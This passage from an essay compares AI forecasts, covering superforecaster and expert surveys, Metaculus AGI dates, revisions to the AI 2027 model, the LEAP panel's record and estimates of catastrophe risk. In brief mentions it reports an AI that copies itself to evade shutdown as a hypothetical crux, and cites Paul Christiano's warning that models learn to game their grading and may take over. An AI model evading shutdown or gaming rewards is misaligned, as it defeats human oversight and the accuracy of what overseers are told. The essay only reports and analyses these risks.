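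The two groups disagreed, however, about four extreme events that METR also asked about, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained even when the groups were asked to suppose that progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts mostly took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

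There were so few participants that one or two different recruits could have changed these medians substantially, and METR warns that some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The experts are also not representative of AI experts in general. Still, the pattern matches the earlier studies, where people also came closer to agreeing on what AI would be able to do than on what the consequences would be.

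### Why the two sides did not converge

Researchers are often reluctant to change their minds, so the strangeness of AI risk doesn't fully explain why disagreement persists. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but no experiment can test forecasts for 2100 now.

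One possible explanation is that the two sides started from different *priors*, the probabilities people hold before considering the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors, know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone is rational. It also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Without that assumption, people can reason perfectly, share everything they know and still disagree.

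When people start from different priors, shared evidence can also widen the gap between their estimates. If a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried researcher at 25% agree that a finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, the sceptic moves to 1% and the researcher to 77%, so the gap triples. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead move them to 0.01% and 3%. To bring the sceptic to 50%, a warning would have to multiply the odds by about a thousand. METR's results on extreme events fit this account, because faster AI progress raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions.

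But the adversarial collaboration doesn't fit this explanation so well. If only the priors differed, a discovery that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown should have multiplied both groups' odds by the same factor. Instead, it would have raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold and left the concerned group's unchanged. The two sides also disagree about what the evidence means, which suggests that they have different general views of the world. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, as you would expect if some of the disagreement has nothing to do with AI.

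Karger and colleagues put more weight on incentives. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts can't be proved wrong in their lifetime. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The incentive explanation is plausible, but a shortage of data would produce much the same pattern. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups mostly agreed on questions with a clear historical record, such as natural pandemics, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

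Reciprocal scoring did not make up for the missing results, because it rewards people for predicting others' forecasts and gives them no reason to notice when the consensus is wrong. People who were better at these predictions gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. The superforecasters also scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

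The choice of participants affects the size of the gap more than its persistence. About half the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute chose the 22 people in its second study because they disagreed. A different selection might have produced medians of, for example, 1% and 5%. But selection does not explain why the same people ended up roughly where they began, in some cases after 80 hours of work.

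A further weakness of all the figures for cruxes is that they are people's guesses about their own future opinions. People might be more alarmed by a warning than they expected, or might find reasons to dismiss a result they had said would convince them. The only direct check so far is weak. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few tournament forecasters, and most kept their estimates. A better check would be to ask the same people the same questions at regular intervals while AI advances, as the institute has done with a larger panel since 2025.

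## Changing AGI dates from Metaculus and the AI 2027 authors

Some AGI forecasters publicly revise their dates whenever they change their minds. Records of these revisions include changes that surveys miss between rounds, and can show whether people who keep moving their dates are also becoming more certain of them.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and update their forecasts at any time. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to tell it from a human, assemble a complicated model car, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. An AI that could do most office jobs but couldn't assemble the model car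 would not count. The prediction market Manifold uses the same criteria for its own question of the same title.

Anthony (2020) posed an easier version of the question on Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The system must pass a simpler Turing test and a test of common sense in language, get good marks in school mathematics, and learn an old video game from under 100 hours of play.

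Between 2020 and 2025, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to a graph reproduced in *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought. Five years of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other 40 from a change in the expected date, from about 2070 to about 2030. The graph comes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose review *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates and that no group's forecasts seemed especially reliable.

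The dates have sometimes moved later. A commenter on the forum discussion *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* pointed out that one Metaculus AGI forecast rose from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, before it started to fall.

The table shows how the range has changed since late 2024. The Metaculus median for the arrival of general AI moved from January 2032 in December 2024 to November 2030 in mid-2026. The quartiles are the dates by which the combined forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance of arrival.

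| Question and reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Interquartile range (years) | Median wait (years) | Range divided by wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, by December 2024 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 15.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| General AI, by February 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| General AI, mid-2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
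| Weakly general AI, by December 2024 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weakly general AI, mid-2026 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

(The waits assume readings on 1 December 2024, 1 February 2025 and 15 June 2026, and could be off by a few months.)

For general AI, the range in years nearly halved. Most of that came from the shorter median wait. If the range had shrunk in proportion to that wait, it would have ended at 9.8 years instead of 8.6. The remaining narrowing is small enough that a different mix of forecasters could explain it, since several hundred people joined in that period. For weakly general AI, the range shrank by a year but grew relative to the wait.

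The change since February 2025 is still some evidence of learning. Forecasters then gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, so suppose they put about 20% on dates before mid-2026. When those dates passed without AGI, that 20% had to move to later dates. With no other news, the median would have moved later, to the old 60th percentile, and the upper quartile to the old 80th. Instead, the upper quartile moved 18 months earlier, so the forecasters must have found some reason to doubt the late dates.

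The forecast for the easier question looks more like one that keeps slipping. By December 2024, the Metaculus median was two years away. Around October 2025, the median for Anthony's question was October 2027, still two years away.

Forecasts on Metaculus are also somewhat inconsistent. Its users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would put it in January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. That order is odd because the general AI question requires a system that can build a model car, which a superintelligence should also be able to do. However, medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. The interquartile range for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence runs from 8 months to almost 10 years, so even someone who knew when weakly general AI would arrive would have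 little idea when superintelligence would follow.

### How the AI 2027 model changed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this date was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The AI Futures Project has since said that by publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

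One of the models behind the scenario forecast when AI would become a *superhuman coder* by extrapolating its *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. A superhuman coder would be as productive as a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs, the model gave a date of January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if each took the same time.

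AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier model in December 2025. With median inputs, it gave a date of December 2031, about five years later than the earlier model's January 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo broke down the delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
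| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs | 1 year |

Very little of the change in the forecast came from observing AI progress. Slower growth in measured time horizons accounts for 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the total. The largest change came from correcting mistakes in the old model, which had left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Under the new model, there is only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. The old model's range could not account for the possibility that the model itself was wrong. Lifland had allowed for this intuitively, with a median of 2030 when the model's was December 2028.

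The new model has three stages. The first predicts the arrival of an *automated coder*, AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This stage extrapolates the time horizon, then adjusts for changes in the growth of computing power and staff, and for AI's help with research.

The second stage is about *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. It ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With median inputs, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the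 last.

The model produces a range of dates because it runs many simulations with different inputs, and some of the most important inputs are guesses. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of a month or 100 years. Lifland's estimate was about 125 years. The shape of the trend matters just as much. Assuming steady doublings moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, to 2034, but using the faster doublings seen recently moved it up to 2030. Another year of measurements would help clarify the trend, but not how long a time horizon an automated coder needs.

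Both forecasters then made their ranges wider than the model's. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085, which gave an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He trusted the new model more than the April one but moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but raised the chances of both very early and very late dates.

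When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up", which would be disconcerting learning. If AGI seemed further away than expected, the remaining probability would spread over more years, partly because computing power and staff will probably grow more slowly later on.

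### Three updates in 2026

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and said they felt "somewhat more confident". They had added two ways of predicting when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave nearly the same date as the time horizon method.

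For the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that uplift (the speed-up factor) minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI was speeding up work at the time. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible value, a speed-up of 4%, would delay it until spring 2030. Uncertainty about how much existing systems help therefore adds more than two years to the range of dates for a future system.

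The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The team also decided to assume in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically possible. This leaves out delays caused by governments, so it could narrow the range of dates without anyone learning anything about AI.

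Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

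Events given a 4% chance sometimes happen even to a calibrated forecaster, so this doesn't prove that the August model was overconfident. But it would favour a forecaster who had given the same event 12% over the model by a factor of three. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion. Their new dates come from several methods, most of which give a date between July 2027 and mid-2028, but those methods again share data. Some rely on METR's estimate and others on what Anthropic reported about its own work.

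### Did the movement reduce uncertainty?

Other forecasters changed their dates in a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, most people who published several AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their forecast moved it earlier again. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* summarises a podcast episode which says that forecasts shortened in 2025 after OpenAI released its o1 and o3 reasoning models, then lengthened later that year as the models' limitations became clear.

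Moving a date later in a year of fast progress can be reasonable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments for expecting much faster progress, which hadn't happened.

Kokotajlo's published medians show how hard it is to compare dates over time, because the milestone keeps changing.

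| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

For a rational forecaster, movement in beliefs should on average match the reduction in uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval in December 2025 was 57.5 years wide. If the distribution is roughly normal, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 years and a variance of about 500. The later shift of a year and a half in the central date, which people interested in AI discussed for weeks, adds only about 2 (1.5 squared) to movement. Lifland's variance therefore needed to fall by less than half a percent to match it.

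Yes-or-no questions aren't much more revealing here. Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and any single move from 50% passes the test exactly, whether or not it was justified. If the new figure is 80%, movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and p(1−p) also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

So the record doesn't show that these forecasters moved too much, but there are signs of noise, which changes forecasts without adding knowledge. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then found on closer examination that this wasn't accurate, and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

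People also seem to have reacted too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them, including Todd's own, underestimated progress. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects one such underestimate. It puts AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about 4 times.

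If the November dates turn out to be right, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 change made its forecast less accurate, even though the change came from correcting real mistakes. The original model would have been nearly right because its errors happened to offset something the better model was missing.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone who gives a narrow range must believe that most of them have worse judgment on the question. The other is that the forecasters' own ranges are broad. Every forecast in a 2023 collection by the research group Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

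Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave an 80% interval early in 2026 that ran from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord's interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, with a median of 2038. His forecast is for *transformative AI*, which could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

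Ord argues for broad timelines, and his interval is about four times as wide in years as Kokotajlo's. In proportional terms, though, Kokotajlo is almost as uncertain, despite his short timelines. His interval runs from about 1 to 25 years ahead, so its far end is 25 times as distant as its near end, compared with 33 times for Ord's.

Ord also gives a reason why ranges may stop narrowing as AGI gets close. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but as the mist thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it. People already disagree about whether current AI counts as AGI, so if the milestone is loosely defined, its date could remain somewhat uncertain even after it has arrived.

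Different definitions also weaken Ord's argument from disagreement. One person's date for automating remote work and another's for AI that transforms science can both be right. Pooling them produces a range broader than anyone's uncertainty about either event.

### The case for tighter ranges

The opposing view is that forecasters now have much better evidence than general arguments about AGI, because they can measure how quickly AI is taking over AI research and several methods point to the same two years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He suspects that much of November's change in forecasts was "people fixing their failure to update previously", and worries that some are now going too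 far.

This case is fairly strong for the automation of AI research and much weaker for what follows. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation. People with long timelines often expect AI to need data from outside AI research before it can surpass experts in other fields, and faster work at Anthropic doesn't test that expectation. Two months earlier, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, made a sceptical case about self-improving AI.

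Lifland and colleagues' estimates also show more uncertainty about the later milestone. Their estimates of the chance that AI surpassing top experts arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, although they work together and had the same evidence. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's estimate was at most 27%. The variance p(1−p) was therefore at most 0.20 then, and it is now between 0.23 and the maximum of 0.25. The new evidence may well have narrowed the range of likely dates, but anyone planning for 2027 now faces more uncertainty about whether such a system will exist by the end of that year.

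Ord's broad range hasn't done especially well either. It gives only a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so a forecaster using it would be nearly as surprised by an arrival in 2027 as someone with a narrow range centred on 2038. A wide range protects against surprise only if it puts enough probability where the outcome falls, and the surprises of the past 18 months have mostly been developments that came earlier than expected.

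Ord and Mowshowitz disagree less about planning than one would expect from their dates. Ord wants more preparation for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, along with slow projects, such as new research fields, that help only if AI takes longer. Mowshowitz, who has much shorter timelines, rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any plan that fails if nothing decisive happens that year.

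## The expert panel that has repeated its questions since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people about once a month under fixed rules, whereas the forecasters in the previous section chose when to publish a new date and which milestone to date. LEAP began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) planned to start repeating old questions in the second year, so the record of changes is still short.

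In the first three surveys, the panel had 339 experts: 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

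About 28% of the people who joined had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.

### Splitting the variation in two

On many questions, panelists give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling at or below. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three values and pool the curves. The law of total variance then splits the pooled forecast's variance into the average variance of the individual curves, which reflects spread, and the variance of their means, which reflects disagreement.

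Suppose two experts forecast the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. Each forecast is 10 points from their average of 20%, so disagreement adds another 100. Individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total variance.

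Now suppose a year of news halves both standard deviations to 5 points but leaves the central forecasts unchanged. The total falls from 200 to 125, and the share due to disagreement rises from 50% to 80%, even though the experts are no further apart. So you need the total, not just the split, to tell whether uncertainty grew or shrank.

Across all the LEAP questions that allow this calculation, experts' individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. A survey that collects only central estimates would therefore miss about half of the variation. The exact split depends on the fitted curves, since experts don't state the outer quarters of their range, but the two spreads are also similar in the raw answers on work hours. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts for 2030 ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range ran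 from 9% to 28%.

The standard deviation of the pooled forecast for work hours was 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, and disagreement among the experts made up the rest. That is about 4.6 points of individual uncertainty and 3.4 of disagreement for 2025, against 16 and 15 for 2030. If the panel's view of 2030 comes to resemble its view of 2025, both will shrink, but disagreement will shrink faster, and the growing agreement will make the experts look better informed than they are. Zarnowitz and Lambros found the same problem in short-range economic forecasts. But individual uncertainty doesn't always make up more of the variance for nearer years. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it made up only 41% for 2027 and 48% for 2040.

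### The first repeated question

In the first survey, panelists estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. They divided 100% probability among its levels. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. Level 10 is as significant as the rise of humans.

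The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average expected level rose by 0.20 (to 8.06), the superforecasters' by 0.39 (to 7.89), and the public's by only 0.07 (to 7.25).

It is less clear whether the forecasts also became tighter, because the institute published averages and most likely levels but no measure of spread. Some results suggest convergence. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, and the share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. But the gap between experts and the public grew.

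The average probabilities don't show much narrowing either. In 2025, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8, where it matters as much as electricity, and a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9, where it matters as much as the Industrial Revolution. In 2026 these figures were 70% and 35%. Measured by p(1−p), uncertainty fell from 0.23 to 0.21 for reaching level 8 and rose from 0.22 to 0.23 for reaching level 9. These averages cover everyone who answered each survey, so a change in who took part could account for differences this small.

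Individuals moved much more than the averages suggest. Over the nine months, 15% of the 264 panelists raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. If the panelists were rational forecasters, the variance of their individual forecasts should have fallen by the same amount on average. A fall of 0.26 is roughly what happens when someone who split their probability evenly among levels 7, 8 and 9 changes to 20%, 60% and 20%. The institute has the individual answers needed to check this. If the typical panelist's range did not narrow that much, part of the movement was noise, such as people reading the scale differently the second time.

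### When the panel expects AGI

The same survey included a question about AGI for the first time. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

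The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

Anyone who quotes 2050 as the panel's date for AGI leaves out the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. (Medians of different questions don't strictly multiply, but the result should be close.)

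Early in 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people in the field, gave a median of 2030 for a more demanding level of ability. That was nine years before the typical expert's lower quartile, even though the range between that expert's quartiles was 26 years wide. Part of the gap may come from the wait for a majority of the panel to agree, but that can hardly explain most of it.

### Forecasts that events overtook

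LEAP is so new that most of its questions are still open, but AI has already reached or nearly reached several levels that the panel expected later.

| Survey | Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027? | 10% | AI-assisted solutions to two of the problems by November 2026 |
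| November–December 2025 | Best score on a hard programming test in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| April–May 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

When the April survey opened, the time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had covered 84% of that growth. The forecast was not yet wrong, but it was hard to reconcile with other answers in the survey. The median expert expected the horizon to more than double in the eight months to December, but thought the next 1.2 doublings, to eight hours, would take until 2030. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028.

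The experts' forecast for the programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, was further off. The median expert expected a best score of 33% on its hard problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that within weeks, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and different models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the test has too few hard problems to show by how much.

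The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Those who gave low figures said the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce.

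In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, by the journalist Kai Williams (2026), describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Williams also reports that superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth survey had given only a 10% chance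 that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Even so, the 2025 question could still resolve as "No". A "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and then agreement from most of a panel of five specialists that AI's contribution was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) appeared two weeks after Alpöge's announcement. The institute considers the proof historic but will not pay until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). There is also a rival 900-page draft, written without AI. If it is correct, the specialists may doubt that proving the Riemann hypothesis required AI, and the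 outcome may depend on Navier–Stokes.

Some of the low forecasts reflected these procedures. Many panelists pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and thought this made an award by 2027 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. The 10% forecast therefore combines doubt about AI's mathematical ability with doubt about the award procedures, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

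This does not by itself show that the panel generally expects too little, because checks made before the deadlines can find only forecasts that were too low. In the 2022 tournament, where the institute scored every question that had closed, experts had also been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. But if AI reaches a level within weeks that was expected in 2030, the forecast was badly wrong however the questions were selected, and AI progress has repeatedly surprised the experts. Their forecast of AI's overall impact had risen by only a fifth of a level before the mathematical results.

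### A question that many panelists may have misread

Several LEAP surveys use three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The survey behind the panel's first report asked experts what percentage of panelists will pick "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The average expert answered 23%, but the report presented this figure as the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario.

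The blogger titotal shows why this matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to do so if it isn't. The expert should then forecast that about 36% of the panel will call it rapid (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). An expert with the same view of the panel who forecast that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted having answered the wrong question, and at least one other panelist probably did too.

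The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. He argued that nobody can score a forecast of something as vague as "rapid progress", but the institute can count votes. Asking about other people's votes also gets useful answers from panelists who would call progress rapid whatever happened. Karger added, fairly, that the report's five main findings rest on other evidence too. But the 23% was the figure closest to what most readers wanted to know, and rewording can't fix it because nobody knows how the panelists interpreted the question.

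Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress to serve as a minimum. It includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032. Calling that "slow" may have led panelists to raise their forecasts. The objection still partly holds for robots, but the mathematical results of 2026 have weakened it for intellectual work.

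### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026 the institute asked panelists to suppose that a scenario had happened and then asked about risk. This avoids the voting problem, because panelists don't have to forecast how others will describe the scenario. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts.

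| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The typical expert's risk estimate for 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but finding out how fast AI is progressing would remove little of the uncertainty. An expert who gives slow and rapid progress equal chances, ignoring anything in between, would put the overall risk at 6%, with a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Learning which scenario is true would move the estimate by 4 percentage points either way, which accounts for 0.04² = 0.0016 of the variance, or about 3%. The other 97% is uncertainty about what happens once the capabilities exist.

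Panelists agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before one that large could happen. Most thought such smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

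Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a warning in November 2026 that sounds far more urgent. He told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of actual help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

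The two forecasts are about different events. AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and people could use AI to kill that many without losing control of it. But this difference reconciles the forecasts only under a strong assumption. If "high" means at least 10%, the panel's 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress fits only if at least nine in ten takeovers would kill less than a tenth of humanity by then. Anyone who finds that implausible has to conclude that Christiano and the median expert disagree about the danger itself. The panel also answered five months before Christiano, without the autumn's evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

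### Economists disagree more about effects than about pace

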